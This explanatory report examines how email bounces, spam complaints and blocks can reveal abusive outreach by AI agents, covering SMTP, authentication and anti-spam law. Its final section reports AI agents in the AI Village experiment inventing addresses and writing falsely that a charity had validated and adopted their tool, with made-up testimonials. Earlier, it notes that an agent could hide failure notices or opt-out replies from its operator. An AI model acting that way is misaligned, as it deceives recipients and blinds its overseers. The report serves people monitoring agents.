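# Email bounce, spam-complaint and block rates as signs of abusive outreach by AI agents

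## How outreach email is delivered and who records the result

Email outreach means writing to people who have not written first, to sell, promote or ask for something. Businesses and charities have done it for decades. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a mailbox. From a single instruction, it can now find the addresses, write the messages and send them. Its operator, the person or organisation that runs it and answers for what it does, may read none of the messages. But receiving servers turn some away, recipients report some as spam, and the companies that carry the mail keep count. Failed deliveries, spam complaints and blocks are distinct signals, and all of them arise outside the agent.

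In *Laying it on thick*, Robin Sloan (2026) reports that by May 2026 there had been a sharp rise in email that seemed to come from one kind of instruction, which was to find 500 writers, bloggers or YouTubers who might hear about the sender's project, write each of them a customised message, and send it from the sender's email account. Some projects were roughly commercial, such as a new web app, and others looked like hobbies. The messages connected the project to the recipient's own work, often an obscure part of it. Sloan minds this more than ordinary bulk promotion because the personal interest is fake, but accepts cold email that is sincerely personal or sincerely impersonal. Sloan saw only the finished messages, not the instructions, and gives no count, so this is one recipient's impression. In Sloan's account, the senders are mostly ordinary people with a project and a mailbox, who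 have far fewer ways than a company to find out what happened to their mail.

### One message, step by step

Suppose an agent works for Smith, who owns the domain bar.com, and has found three people to email at foo.com: Jones, Brown and Green.

The agent writes the text and calls a tool to send it. The tool may use Smith's own mailbox, as in Sloan's example, or a sending service such as Amazon SES, which transmits email for its customers. According to AWS's *How email sending works in Amazon SES*, a program asks SES to send a message, and SES accepts the request if it is valid, then passes the message on over the internet, usually at once. The agent may get a success response when the service accepts the request, before the message has reached foo.com.

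The sending server next looks up foo.com in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, to find the machine that accepts its mail. If the agent has guessed a company's domain and it doesn't exist, the attempt ends with an error. Otherwise the two servers connect and exchange commands and numbered replies in the sequence set by the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008) includes a sample session with the same names. The version below is shorter, and its server defers the mail for Brown instead of accepting it immediately.

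| Sending server transmits | Receiving server replies | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `EHLO bar.com` | `250 foo.com greets bar.com` | The session is open |
| `MAIL FROM:<Smith@bar.com>` | `250 OK` | The server notes where to report failures |
| `RCPT TO:<Jones@foo.com>` | `250 OK` | Acceptance: mail for Jones may come |
| `RCPT TO:<Brown@foo.com>` | `450 mailbox unavailable` | Temporary refusal: try again later |
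| `RCPT TO:<Green@foo.com>` | `550 No such user here` | Permanent refusal |
| `DATA` | `354 Start mail input` | The server is ready for the text |
| The text, then a line with a single dot | `250 OK` | The server takes charge of Jones's copy |

(An agent that tailors every message would go through this once per recipient, with the same possible replies.)

The first digit of each reply shows the outcome. A 2 means success, a 3 means that the server is waiting for more, a 4 means a temporary failure and a 5 a permanent one. Klensin's rule of thumb is that a failure is temporary if the identical command could succeed later with nothing changed at either end. So Smith's side should try Brown again later but should not repeat the request for Green. Software has to act on the number, not the words after it, and goes by the first digit alone when the number is unfamiliar. The Internet Engineering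 Task Force (IETF), which publishes these standards, has approved a successor text, *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, with no breaking changes. The IETF's *Revision of core Email specifications (emailcore)* shows that the text was still waiting for publication in May 2026.

A single three-digit code can cover several causes. Klensin uses 550 when the server cannot find the mailbox, when the sender has no access to it, and when the server rejects the command "for policy reasons". The code 450 likewise covers both a busy mailbox and a temporary policy block. Smith therefore cannot tell from a 550 alone whether the agent made up Green's address or foo.com rejected the message for policy reasons. A second, three-part code often helps. Its first part is again 2, 4 or 5, and the rest narrows down the cause. The official list of these codes is IANA's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP) Enhanced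 Status Codes Registry* (2008). Gmail's refusals include such a code and a stated reason. In Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, for instance, 4.7.23 means that Gmail has temporarily slowed a sender's mail because the DNS records for the sending machine are missing or do not match.

Some receiving servers use greylisting, which means they refuse the first attempt with a temporary 4xx code to test whether the sender tries again. A single 450 is therefore no evidence against Smith's agent. Reputable servers retry after several minutes, while many spammers do not keep track of which messages to resend. Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues (2022), in *Not that Simple*, ran test servers with and without greylisting and found that it cut spam by about half without harming regular delivery.

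### After the server accepts

After the final `250 OK`, foo.com is responsible for either delivering Jones's copy or reporting that it could not. That report can come late, for example if the server accepted the mail on behalf of another machine and then found that the mailbox no longer exists. It must then send a failure notice to the return address from the MAIL command. According to *Bounced email messages*, a help page from Twilio, another sending service, these notices arrive minutes or hours after acceptance, so the statistics can show one message as both delivered and bounced. A late notice may also lack the message's identifier, which makes it harder to match to a particular outreach email. Twilio adds that most failures are reported during the exchange itself, and that most large mailbox providers (the companies that receive and store mail for users, such as Gmail, Yahoo or Outlook.com)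 report failures only during the exchange. Late notices come more from corporate and small-business domains, where an agent looking for business customers would be sending its email.

The sender may also receive no report. Klensin concedes that practice permits a server to accept mail and then drop it silently, but calls this extremely dangerous and would reserve it for messages that are almost certainly fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate. For hostile content, the default is not to send a notice, so the sender can get less feedback about the worst mail than about other mail.

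If the provider doesn't reject or discard the message, its filter puts it in the inbox or the junk folder. SMTP has no reply code for that choice, so the sending server receives the same 250 reply either way. Jones may then read the message, answer it, ignore it or report it. According to AWS's *Understanding email deliverability in Amazon SES*, when a recipient clicks "Mark as Spam", the mail program moves the message to the spam folder and forwards it to the mailbox provider. The sending service receives the complaint only if it has a feedback loop with the provider, which is an arrangement for passing on complaints, and the provider concludes that the sender is a spammer.

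### Whose mail it is

Before any of these reactions can count for or against Smith, the provider has to know that the mail really comes from bar.com. SMTP alone is little help. Its designers did not make authenticity a priority, as Holzbauer and colleagues note, and Klensin warns that even fairly casual users can make a message appear to come from somewhere else. Every message in fact has two sender addresses, the return address in the MAIL command and the From line that Jones reads, and the protocol does not require them to agree. Providers rely on a set of identifiers and checks that grew up around it:

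- The sending domain is the name after the @ sign, here bar.com. Its owner controls its DNS records, and most of the checks consist of looking something up there.
- The internet address, or IP address, is the number of the machine that opens the connection. It often belongs to a sending service, and many customers may share it.
- Reverse DNS leads from that number back to a host name. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require that the host name in turn lead forward to the same number.
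- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) is a public list of the machines that may send in a domain's name. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, sets out the format and the check.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a cryptographic signature on the message. The domain that signs thereby claims "some responsibility" for it, as Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, put it.
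- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) ties these checks to the From line. A message passes if SPF or DKIM passes for a domain that matches the one Jones sees. The domain's owner can also state how receivers should treat failures.

The matching stops a stranger from using Smith's name. Herr and Levine, in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current version of that standard, give the example of a message whose From line reads news.example.com. Under the usual, relaxed setting, a valid signature from foo.example.com counts because both names are under example.com, but one from foo.example.net does not. Likewise, if a sending service signs Smith's mail only with its own domain, the signature is genuine but does not authenticate the mail as coming from bar.com.

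Passing these checks does not indicate whether Jones wanted the message. Herr and Levine state that a pass carries no "value assertion" about the message or the domain's owner, and that even a bad actor can publish an SPF record and pass the SPF check. The checks validate only the domain, not the part of the address before the @ sign, so they cannot establish which person at bar.com wrote the message, or whether a person wrote it at all. An agent that sends from Smith's account passes every check that Smith's own emails pass, which is correct because Smith gave it the account.

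Authentication still helps anyone judging the agent, because it links the other evidence to a domain. Once a message passes DMARC, Herr and Levine explain, the receiver can treat it as part of a stream that reliably belongs to the domain, and can assess the domain's reputation on that basis. Mail that fails should not affect that reputation. Internet addresses are weaker evidence because, as Google warns, one sender's activity on a shared address affects the reputation of everyone using it, so a provider may refuse Smith's mail because of what another customer did. A bad record for bar.com itself is harder to explain away, although Smith's human colleagues may be sending from it too.

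### Who can see what

The sender, the sending service and the receiving provider can each see some of the results. Amazon SES customers can look up bounce rates, opens and clicks, broken down by receiving provider and sender identity. AWS also monitors what customers send for malicious, unsolicited or low-quality mail, and may place an account under review or pause its sending, according to its *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs*. Google offers senders dashboards, called Postmaster Tools, with figures on spam reports, failed deliveries, authentication and reputation for mail to Gmail users.

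Two of these sources can reveal mail that the operator did not know about. Google's *Sender requirements & Postmaster Tools FAQ* mentions that the authentication dashboard may be empty for a domain that sends no email, so activity there for a supposedly idle domain would be a reason to ask what the agent has been doing. DMARC lets a domain's owner ask receivers for regular reports on all mail that uses the domain, whichever service sent it, but receivers don't have to send them.

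| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its instructions, the addresses it found, the text it wrote, the response its sending tool gave, and whatever arrives in a mailbox it manages | The filter's decision, and most complaints |
| Operator | The agent's log; delivery figures, if it uses a sending service; Postmaster Tools and DMARC reports, if it owns the domain | Which folder each message went to, and why a given person complained |
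| Sending service | Everything the customer sends through it, the receiving servers' replies, and complaints from feedback loops | The agent's instructions, and mail that the customer sends by another route |
| Mailbox provider | All mail that reaches its own users, the filter's decisions, and its users' spam reports | Mail to other providers, and the agent's instructions |
| Recipient | The message, and whether its claims about the recipient are true | The other 499 messages |
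| Blocklist maintainer (publishes a list of internet addresses or domains from which receivers may refuse mail) | Mail to addresses it watches, and reports that others send it | What happens in ordinary inboxes |

Sloan's correspondents may not meet either of the two conditions in the operator's row. Someone who lets an agent send from a personal gmail.com address owns no domain and has no account with a sending service. That person learns of problems from failure notices and irritated replies, or when the provider restricts the account.

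An external signal is evidence about an agent's conduct that a party other than the agent has recorded. By contrast, an agent writes its own log and might falsely record "500 messages sent". Even an honest entry can mislead, because it counts requests that a tool accepted. If receiving servers refused 60 of the messages during the exchange and returned 10 more that evening, at most 430 got through, but the log won't show this unless someone adds the failures to it. A record of tool calls kept by the operator's software is harder for the agent to falsify, but it has the same limitation. The sending service has records of the refusals, and the mailbox providers have records of any complaints.

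A signal that starts outside the agent can still reach the operator through it. Late failure notices go to the return address, and if the agent manages that mailbox, it reads them first and could file, summarise or delete them. It could do the same with a recipient's reply asking the sender to stop. To see signals the agent can't alter or withhold, the operator has to read the other party's records directly, in the sending service's console or in Postmaster Tools, under a login the agent does not have.

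## Where marketing becomes spam or fraud

Before Smith can use records of refusals and complaints, it has to be clear what they are evidence of. People call a message spam because they never asked for it, because they did not want it, or because it misled them. These are separate properties:

- Unsolicited mail goes to someone who neither asked for it nor agreed to it beforehand. The sender can usually establish this before sending.
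- Unwanted mail goes to someone who would rather not have had it. Only the recipient can judge that, and only afterwards.
- Deceptive mail misleads the recipient about something that matters, such as who sent it or what it offers. Detecting this means checking the message against the facts, which the recipient may not know.

An unexpected job offer is unsolicited but probably welcome. A newsletter that Jones signed up for years ago may now be unwanted. The fake personal interest that Sloan describes could please a recipient who believes it.

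When the US Congress passed its main email law, the CAN-SPAM Act, in 2003, it found that unsolicited commercial email made up over half of all email and that most of it was fraudulent or deceptive in some respect (U.S. Code, *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing*, 2022). At that time, an unsolicited commercial message was fair evidence of deception. AI agents weaken that link because an honest person can now use one to send hundreds of truthful messages that nobody asked for.

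### Definitions of spam

Spamhaus, which maintains blocklists, and the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG) strongly influence what the email trade counts as spam. M3AAWG is an industry body whose members include Microsoft, Apple, Google and Yahoo, according to Spam Resource's *New M3AAWG publication* (2025). Huggins Law's *Direct Marketing Via E-mail* gives an older definition of spam from the UK's former trade department.

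| Definition | Unsolicited? | Unwanted? | Deceptive? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus: spam | Yes | No | No | Sent in bulk |
| M3AAWG, November 2025: deceptive cold email | Yes | No | Yes, because it imitates one-to-one mail | Seeks business or professional benefit |
| UK trade department: spam | Yes | Indirectly, because the sender made no attempt to find interested people | No | Commercial, sent in bulk |
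| CAN-SPAM: unlawful email | No | Only once the recipient has opted out | Yes, for false headers and subject lines | Mostly limited to commercial mail; some duties apply to honest mail too |
| A recipient's press of the spam button | No | Yes | No | None |

Spamhaus accepts that a one-to-one message to a stranger can be legitimate. It objects to automated mail sent in bulk, meaning a batch with "substantively identical content". It counts mail as spam when a language model rewords one basic message many times. But if an agent has read each recipient's work and tailored each message, repeating only the request at the end, the definition doesn't make clear whether the mail counts as bulk.

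M3AAWG has since broadened its position. *Sender Best Common Practices* (M3AAWG, August 2026) calls unsolicited email abusive whenever an otherwise legitimate business uses it to seek a relationship with a stranger. That wording does not mention deception, although the document refers readers to the earlier position for details.

### What US law permits

CAN-SPAM does not require consent. It applies to email whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and the FTC's compliance guide stresses that it is not limited to bulk mail and makes no exception for mail between businesses. Among the messages that Sloan received, a pitch for a commercial web app would fall under the act, but a note about a hobby probably would not. The sender of a commercial message must:

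- use accurate header information, including the From line and the sending domain;
- write a subject line that does not mislead the reader about the content;
- identify the message clearly as an advertisement or solicitation, unless the recipient has already consented to receive it;
- include a valid physical postal address;
- explain how to opt out, and keep that route working for at least 30 days after sending;
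- stop within 10 business days of an opt-out request, and not pass the address on.

A sales message that poses as a fan letter is hard to reconcile with the duty to identify it as an advertisement. If the agent manages the mailbox that receives opt-out requests, a request still starts the 10-day period for honoring it, even if the agent files it away unread.

The maximum penalty is $53,088 for each email that breaks the rules. The FTC set that figure in January 2025, and it still applies because Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told US agencies to keep the 2025 levels. The theoretical maximum for 500 unlawful messages is therefore about $26.5 million.

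The CAN-SPAM Act was written long before AI agents and refers only to persons. It makes a person responsible for a message if they originate or transmit it, or induce someone else to do so, and the natural reading is that people are responsible for what their agents send. Not having read the messages is only a partial defence. A misleading subject line is unlawful if the sender knew it was likely to mislead, or if the circumstances made that plain, but the FTC can obtain an order to stop without proving what the sender knew.

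Some ways of finding addresses make an unlawful message a more serious violation. One is collecting them automatically from a website that carries a notice against it. Another is generating them by combining names, letters or numbers, as an agent does when it tries jones@foo.com, then j.jones@foo.com, then jjones@foo.com. Neither method violates the act if the message complies. If it does not, an internet access provider harmed by the mail can sue. The damages include messages the sender only attempted to transmit, so guesses that bounced can increase them.

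The same act created a crime, section 1037 of Title 18. Under the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with electronic mail* (2011), it is an offence to register five or more email or online user accounts, or two or more domain names, with information that materially falsifies who the registrant is, and then to send multiple commercial messages from any combination of them. "Multiple" means more than 100 messages in 24 hours, more than 1,000 in 30 days or more than 10,000 in a year. The same message counts apply to the section's other offences:

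- sending through a computer without authorisation;
- relaying mail to mislead people about its origin;
- materially falsifying headers;
- falsely claiming to be the registrant of five or more internet addresses.

An agent that sends 500 commercial messages in an afternoon exceeds the daily threshold. If it spreads them over 20 days, at 25 a day, it stays below all three thresholds. The number of accounts matters only if the registrations are false, so using many sender identities under Smith's real name is not a crime under this provision. The basic penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum term rises to three years for 20 or more falsified accounts, 10 or more falsified domains, or more than 2,500 messages in 24 hours, among other grounds. It rises to five years if the sender acted to further another felony or has a relevant earlier conviction. The offence also requires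 that the person acted knowingly, so if an agent invented the registrants without being told to, prosecutors would have to show that Smith knew.

### Where the sender needs consent first

By contrast, Article 13 of the European Union's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002) allows direct marketing by email only to people who have given prior consent. As an exception, a business that obtained a customer's address during a sale may use it to advertise its own similar products, as long as the customer can easily object, both when the business collects the address and in every later message. The consent rule protects natural persons, and member states decide how far to protect companies. Article 13 also bans marketing emails that conceal or disguise the sender or lack a valid address for opt-out requests, whether the recipient is a person or a company.

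The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU, in *The Privacy and Electronic Communications (EC Directive) Regulations 2003*, which require consent for marketing email to individual subscribers. An agent that writes to a UK company's mailbox does not need consent under this rule, although data protection law may still apply to the address of a named employee. Charities gained an exception on 5 February 2026. They may now email people who have expressed an interest in their cause or offered to support it, according to *Charities given new flexibility to contact supporters under data law change* (2026), from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data Use and Access Act* (2026) confirms that the maximum fine under the regulations is now £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover.

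Canada also requires consent, but a sender may infer it from conduct. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Email marketing law best practices* gives the example of a customer who bought something within the past two years. Each message must identify the sender and offer a way to unsubscribe, and penalties can reach $10 million per violation.

The same message can therefore be lawful to send to someone in Ohio and unlawful to send to someone in Lyon. Congress noted in 2003 that an email address does not show where its owner is. An agent with a list of gmail.com addresses cannot tell from the addresses alone which rule applies to each recipient.

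### When deception becomes wire fraud

In the US, the usual charge for fraud by email is wire fraud. Prosecutors must prove a fraudulent scheme, an intent to defraud, and the use of interstate wire communications to carry it out, according to *Email fraud*, a page by the defence lawyer Robert M. Helfend. The maximum sentence is normally 20 years. The charge requires no minimum number of messages and applies whether or not the victim had agreed to receive email.

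To be fraud, a scheme has to aim at money or other property, so many lies don't qualify. A false compliment at the top of an honest sales message is deceptive, but the buyer still gets what the message offered. An invented track record that persuades someone to pay is much closer to fraud. Agents have already put false endorsements in emails to charities, and whether that is fraud depends on what the endorsements were meant to obtain and who intended it. An operator who did not know about the lie may lack the intent, but that defence is harder to maintain once a recipient has written to point out the lie and the operator lets the agent carry on.

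### Whether it matters who pressed send

On Christmas Day 2025, an agent in AI Village, a public experiment that gives AI models tools such as email, sent the programmer Rob Pike an unsolicited message of appreciation. Pike's angry public reply spread widely. The agents had instructions to do random acts of kindness, but nobody had told them to use email. Andrew Bonar, co-founder of emailexpert, concludes from the incident in the site's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* that mail sent without a human-level decision to send it is "almost certainly spam".

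Parts of Bonar's case are weak. Bonar calls the messages textbook spam by Spamhaus's definition, but does not show that their content was substantively identical, as that definition requires. Bonar also treats the agents' checking of the Sent folder as "simulated engagement". In the email trade, that term normally means faking opens and replies to deceive filters, and checking one's own Sent folder does not do that.

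The opposing view is that consent and relevance determine whether a message is spam. A contributor to a mailing list about spam filtering, preserved by The Mail Archive (2025), gives the example of a web page that invites readers to report errors to a particular address. A message to that address about a real error is not spam, whoever sends it, but a message about anything else is. By this standard, an agent that reported a mistake on the page would be doing what the owner asked, while a person who typed 500 irrelevant pitches by hand would be spamming. European law fits this view because its consent rule for email applies whether a person or a program sends the message.

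The opposing view is right about the definition, but Bonar's rule still works as a rough prediction. A message that no person decided to send is more likely to be unwanted, though it may still be welcome. Writing to a stranger used to take a person a few minutes, which limited the number of messages and gave the writer a reason to choose recipients carefully. An agent removes most of that work. Senders' claims that their messages are relevant are also poor evidence. In Word to the Wise's *The Economics of Cold Outreach* (2024), a consultant who had access to more than 100,000 supposedly personalised and targeted emails calls the claim of targeting "a lie".

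### Three constructed cases

Suppose first that Smith runs a charity, and the agent buys a list of 5,000 private addresses and sends each a truthful appeal for donations. This is probably lawful in the US. A plain request for a gift does not promote a commercial product or service, so most of CAN-SPAM does not apply, though it might if the email sold tickets to a gala. In the EU, the appeal is unlawful without the recipients' prior consent if national law treats fundraising as direct marketing. UK law does, as the ICO's *Planning ahead* makes clear. The UK's new exception for charities would not help, because the charity must have obtained the details directly from the recipient (PAVO, *New electronic marketing rules for charities*). M3AAWG regards mail to bought lists as abusive whatever its purpose. Many recipients would object, and an old list would also produce many hard bounces.

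In the second case, the agent sends a single email to a firm's accounts clerk with an invoice for work that nobody did. The address is correct and the amount is plausible. This is wire fraud in the US if someone intended to obtain the money this way and the message crossed state lines. Section 1037 does not cover a single email. In the EU, the fraud is a crime under member states' own laws, whether or not the firm had agreed to receive marketing. The clerk is unlikely to object, because a convincing false invoice looks routine. By the time the firm discovers the loss, it may not think to report the email as spam.

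The third case is a truthful sales message that hides who sent it. The agent offers 50 office managers a real product at its real price, but writes in the name of an invented consultancy and gives no postal address. The false From line and the missing address each violate CAN-SPAM. Fifty messages are too few for section 1037, and wire fraud is unlikely if buyers receive what they paid for. In the EU, concealing the sender makes the message unlawful even if the recipients had consented to marketing. The managers see an ordinary sales email, so they would probably object about as often as if it carried Smith's name, unless someone looked up the consultancy.

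The false invoice is the most serious wrong of the three, but it could leave the cleanest delivery record, with one accepted message, no bounce and no complaint. The charity appeal contains no lie and would probably have the worst record. Bounces mainly measure bad addresses, and complaints mainly measure how unwanted the mail is. Deception affects either signal only indirectly, for example when recipients notice a lie and report it, or when a sender hides behind a new domain that filters treat more cautiously because it has no history. An operator has to read an agent's messages and check them against the facts to find out whether it is lying.

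## Bounce rates

A bounce is a message that the receiving side did not deliver. It is hard if the failure is permanent and soft if it is temporary, and the bounce rate is the number of bounces divided by the number of messages sent. For example, an agent's email to a nonexistent address is a hard bounce, and the receiving server may reply "No such user here". If the mailbox is only temporarily unavailable, the bounce is soft, and it is no longer counted if a later attempt succeeds.

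Sending services watch hard bounces because people who ask for mail nearly always give a working address, while someone who has bought, guessed or invented addresses can't be sure they work. But a bounce rate can be high for other reasons, and two companies can report quite different rates for the same campaign.

### Which failures count against the address list

Email companies define "hard" and "soft" bounces differently. Mailgun, a sending service, calls a bounce hard when the receiving server cannot find the recipient or reports that the recipient does not exist. Cloudflare also includes every other case in which the server permanently rejects the recipient. Adobe, whose marketing software sends email, counts problems with the sender's reputation as soft bounces. A message refused because of the sending domain's poor reputation may therefore be a hard bounce at one company and a soft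 one at another. AgentMail, which provides email for AI agents, retries temporary failures and treats them as permanent after several attempts, according to its help page *Why are my emails bouncing?*, so a mailbox that stays full ends up in the same category as one that never existed.

When judging an agent, it matters whether a bounce means "no such user" or "refused by policy". A nonexistent mailbox is evidence about the address list. A server refuses mail by policy because of the sender or the message, so the address may still be valid.

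Receiving servers can reject most of a spam run for policy reasons alone. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) examined spam sent through residential proxies, which are household internet connections that relay other people's traffic, and reports that 76% of the connections that got as far as sending a message ended in a rejection. The servers attributed 30% of these rejections to blocklists and 69% to the content of the message, and nearly all the rest had failed authentication. Bad addresses are not among the causes, partly because a server usually refuses an unknown recipient before the sender transmits any text, so those attempts would not be in the 76%. The figure does not mean that the spammers invented three quarters of their addresses.

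The receiving server's full reply usually shows whether a message bounced because the address was bad or because the server blocked it. In the standard three-part codes, 5.1.1 means the mailbox does not exist and 5.7.1 means the server refused to authorise the message. Amazon SES gives customers this reply in the diagnosticCode field, alongside its own classification of the bounce, and AWS's *How do I avoid Amazon SES email high bounce rates?* recommends checking both. Word to the Wise points out that mail can also fail because of routing or DNS faults, which are unrelated to the sender's list or the receiver's filter.

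Bounces that arrive hours later are harder to sort. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) warns researchers who email large numbers of system operators about security problems that failure notices follow no standard form. Automatic replies to messages that did arrive land in the same mailbox and can look similar. Someone has to go through the notices by hand. Smith's agent could do that work if it sends from an ordinary mailbox, but then it would be reporting its own bounce rate.

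### One campaign, five bounce rates

In the earlier example of a 500-message campaign, receiving servers refused 60 messages during the exchange and returned 10 more that evening. Suppose that 30 of the 60 were sent to nonexistent mailboxes, 20 were permanently refused for policy reasons, and 10 were sent to mailboxes that stayed full. The 10 returned later were all sent to nonexistent mailboxes. Greylisting delayed another 25 messages, which were delivered on the second attempt.

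| What counts as a bounce | Bounces | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every refusal of a first attempt, including greylisting | 85 | 17% |
| Every message that never arrived | 70 | 14% |
| Every permanent failure, including refusals by policy | 60 | 12% |
| Every nonexistent mailbox | 40 | 8% |
| Nonexistent mailboxes reported during the exchange | 30 | 6% |

Amazon SES comes closest to the 8%. AWS counts only permanent failures, such as an address that does not exist, and leaves out full mailboxes and refusals caused by blocked IP addresses. However, its advice page on high bounce rates lists blocks by mailbox providers among the causes of a sudden rise, so an operator whose SES figure jumps should read the refusal messages before blaming the address list. AWS would review Smith's account at 8% and might stop it from sending at 12%.

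The denominator matters as much. AWS calculates the rate over a "representative volume", an amount of mail that reflects how the customer normally sends, rather than over a fixed period. It leaves out mail to domains that the customer has verified as its own, so test messages within bar.com do not improve the rate, but ordinary business mail does. If Smith's colleagues send 4,500 messages through the same account and 45 of them bounce, the account as a whole has 85 bounces in 5,000 messages. This is a healthy rate of 1.7%, although 8% of the agent's messages bounced. To measure the agent's bounce rate, an operator has to count its messages separately.

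Suppression lists, which hold addresses that have already failed, also affect the bounce rate. For up to 14 days after an address causes a hard bounce for any SES customer, AWS may record Smith's message to it as a hard bounce without attempting delivery. AWS also keeps a list for each account, and once an address has failed for Smith, later messages to it are not sent. A second mailing to the same bad list will therefore have a much lower bounce rate than the first, even if the agent is no better at finding addresses.

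### What a high rate suggests about the addresses

Mailbox providers see a high bounce rate as a sign of poor list management and possibly of unsolicited mail, according to AWS's *Reputation metrics messages*. Mailgun's *How to lower your bounce rate* gives bad mailing lists as the most common reason Mailgun blocks customers. Addresses bounce for slightly different reasons depending on where they came from. A bought list contains people who have since changed jobs or closed accounts. A guessed address such as j.jones@foo.com may not match the company's address format. An invented address may not even have a valid domain.

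The usual figures for how fast email addresses go bad are less certain than they seem. ZeroBounce, which sells address checking, says at least 23% of a list goes bad each year. Its underlying data, in a company release that MEXC republished, cover more than 11 billion addresses checked in 2025, of which more than 2.6 billion were invalid. That is about 24%, so the "yearly decay" may simply be the share of bad addresses among those that customers submitted. Customers have more reason to pay for a check when they doubt a list, which would push the figure up. If the 5,000 bought addresses in the charity example were typical of those ZeroBounce checks, about 1,150 of the appeals would bounce at the 23% rate.

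Careful senders with good motives can also get many bounces. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) describes a May 2023 campaign in which researchers sent 111,951 emails to warn domain owners about errors in their SPF records. They wrote mostly to postmaster@ and security@, which an internet standard reserves for such purposes, and sent one message per second to stay off blocklists. They considered a large number of bounces an obvious consequence of a campaign that size. The bounces correctly indicated that the emails were unsolicited and that the researchers had, in effect, guessed the addresses, but not whether the warnings were useful or true.

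Email from senders who had consent can also bounce. AWS mentions sign-up forms, where a visitor mistypes an address and the confirmation message bounces. A charity that emails its donor list for the first time in three years may find that many addresses have lapsed, although every donor on it once agreed to hear from the charity.

### Clayton's test of 2004

Clayton's *Stopping Spam by Extrusion Detection* describes how a large British internet provider used delivery failures to find spam, and gives the system's results for four weeks in March 2004. The numbers are old, but the design and its mistakes are still instructive.

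The provider wanted to find customers whose computers outsiders had hijacked to relay spam, not customers who meant to send it. Customers could send their mail through a central server, which logged the sender, recipients and outcome of each delivery, but not the content. Simply measuring the share of each customer's mail that failed turned up three or four new spam sources a day, along with many hundreds of false alarms.

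Much of the trouble came from machines that answered spam. They accepted a junk message and then sent a rejection notice, or a holiday reply, to its return address. Since the spammer had forged that address, the notice failed as well, and a customer who was receiving spam looked like one who was sending it. Other customers forwarded all their mail, junk included, to staff elsewhere whose servers refused it. Clayton therefore added rules, which a program applied to each customer's mail once a day:

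1. Group the mail by sender address. If an address has more than five failures and at most 100 successful deliveries, assume that it sends rejection notices and set its mail aside. If it has more than five failures and more than 100 successes, assume that it is a mailing list and set that aside too.
2. Cancel these exemptions for a customer who appears to run more than one mailing list or more than two sources of rejection notices. Spammers kept changing the sender address to get past filters, while most honest software did not.
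3. If more than four messages go to the same recipient, assume that the customer is forwarding mail.
4. Report the customer if more than 40 of the remaining emails failed. An email to one, two or three recipients counts as failed if none of them could receive it, and an email to more recipients counts if over 25% could not.
5. Also report the customer if a separate score exceeds 100. Each reply that calls the message spam adds 10 points, and so does each delay of acceptance with a 4xx code. A request to try later, made as soon as the server hears the recipient's name, adds one point. An email that fails for more than three recipients at once adds three.

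During the 28 days, 84,562 customers sent about 33.4 million emails through the server. The program found 56 spam relays, missed 10 and raised 69 false alarms, so 45% of its alarms were correct and it found 85% of the relays Clayton knew of. The true share of relays found may be lower, because Clayton could count a missed relay only if a more sensitive version of the program or an outside report had revealed it.

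Honest customers very rarely triggered an alarm, but they so outnumbered relays (66 known cases among more than 84,000 customers) that most alarms were false. There were two or three false alarms a day, which staff could dismiss by looking at the records.

Badly kept mailing lists caused 36 of the 69 false alarms. In another 22 cases, a customer really did have more than 40 failed deliveries in a day, without sending spam. The other 11 were four customers who forwarded spam to people working elsewhere, four whose computers identified themselves to the server under varying names for innocent reasons, two virus infections and one email loop.

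The ten relays it missed matter more for AI agents. One spammer accounted for seven of them. This spammer kept the same sender address and had a good address list, so most of the messages arrived, and Clayton could not tell the traffic from a legitimate mailing list. The spam was noticed only because several unrelated customers seemed to be running the same mailing list.

Smith's agent would look much like that spammer. It would send from one address, with 70 failures and 430 successes in a day, so it would meet the first rule's definition of a mailing list and the program would set its mail aside. Clayton expected spammers to adapt by sending less and varying their identities less. An agent that writes a few hundred emails under its operator's name already does both, so the 45% and 85% figures do not apply to it.

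### The AI Village emails

Bounces give useful but incomplete evidence about an agent, as AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (November 2025) shows. Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. The agents made up most of the addresses, and only a few dozen messages reached a person.

The charities heard about a tool that checks whether people are eligible for benefits. Claude Opus 4.1 had built it after the organisers asked the agents to reduce global poverty. One charity, Heifer International, replied separately to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and declined both times. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and told the other agents that Heifer had validated the tool and that this counted as social proof.

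The claim became more exaggerated from one email to the next. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast it loaded, though another AI agent, o3, had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and invented one or two other charities that were about to adopt it. Opus 4.1 had correctly understood its own rejection, and its notes contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof, but its emails eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". AI Village found no stated intent to lie in the agents' written reasoning, and suggests that the models held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

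The pitch to the journalists, for a daily word puzzle, contained similar fabrications. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using the puzzle, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied made-up testimonials and user numbers.

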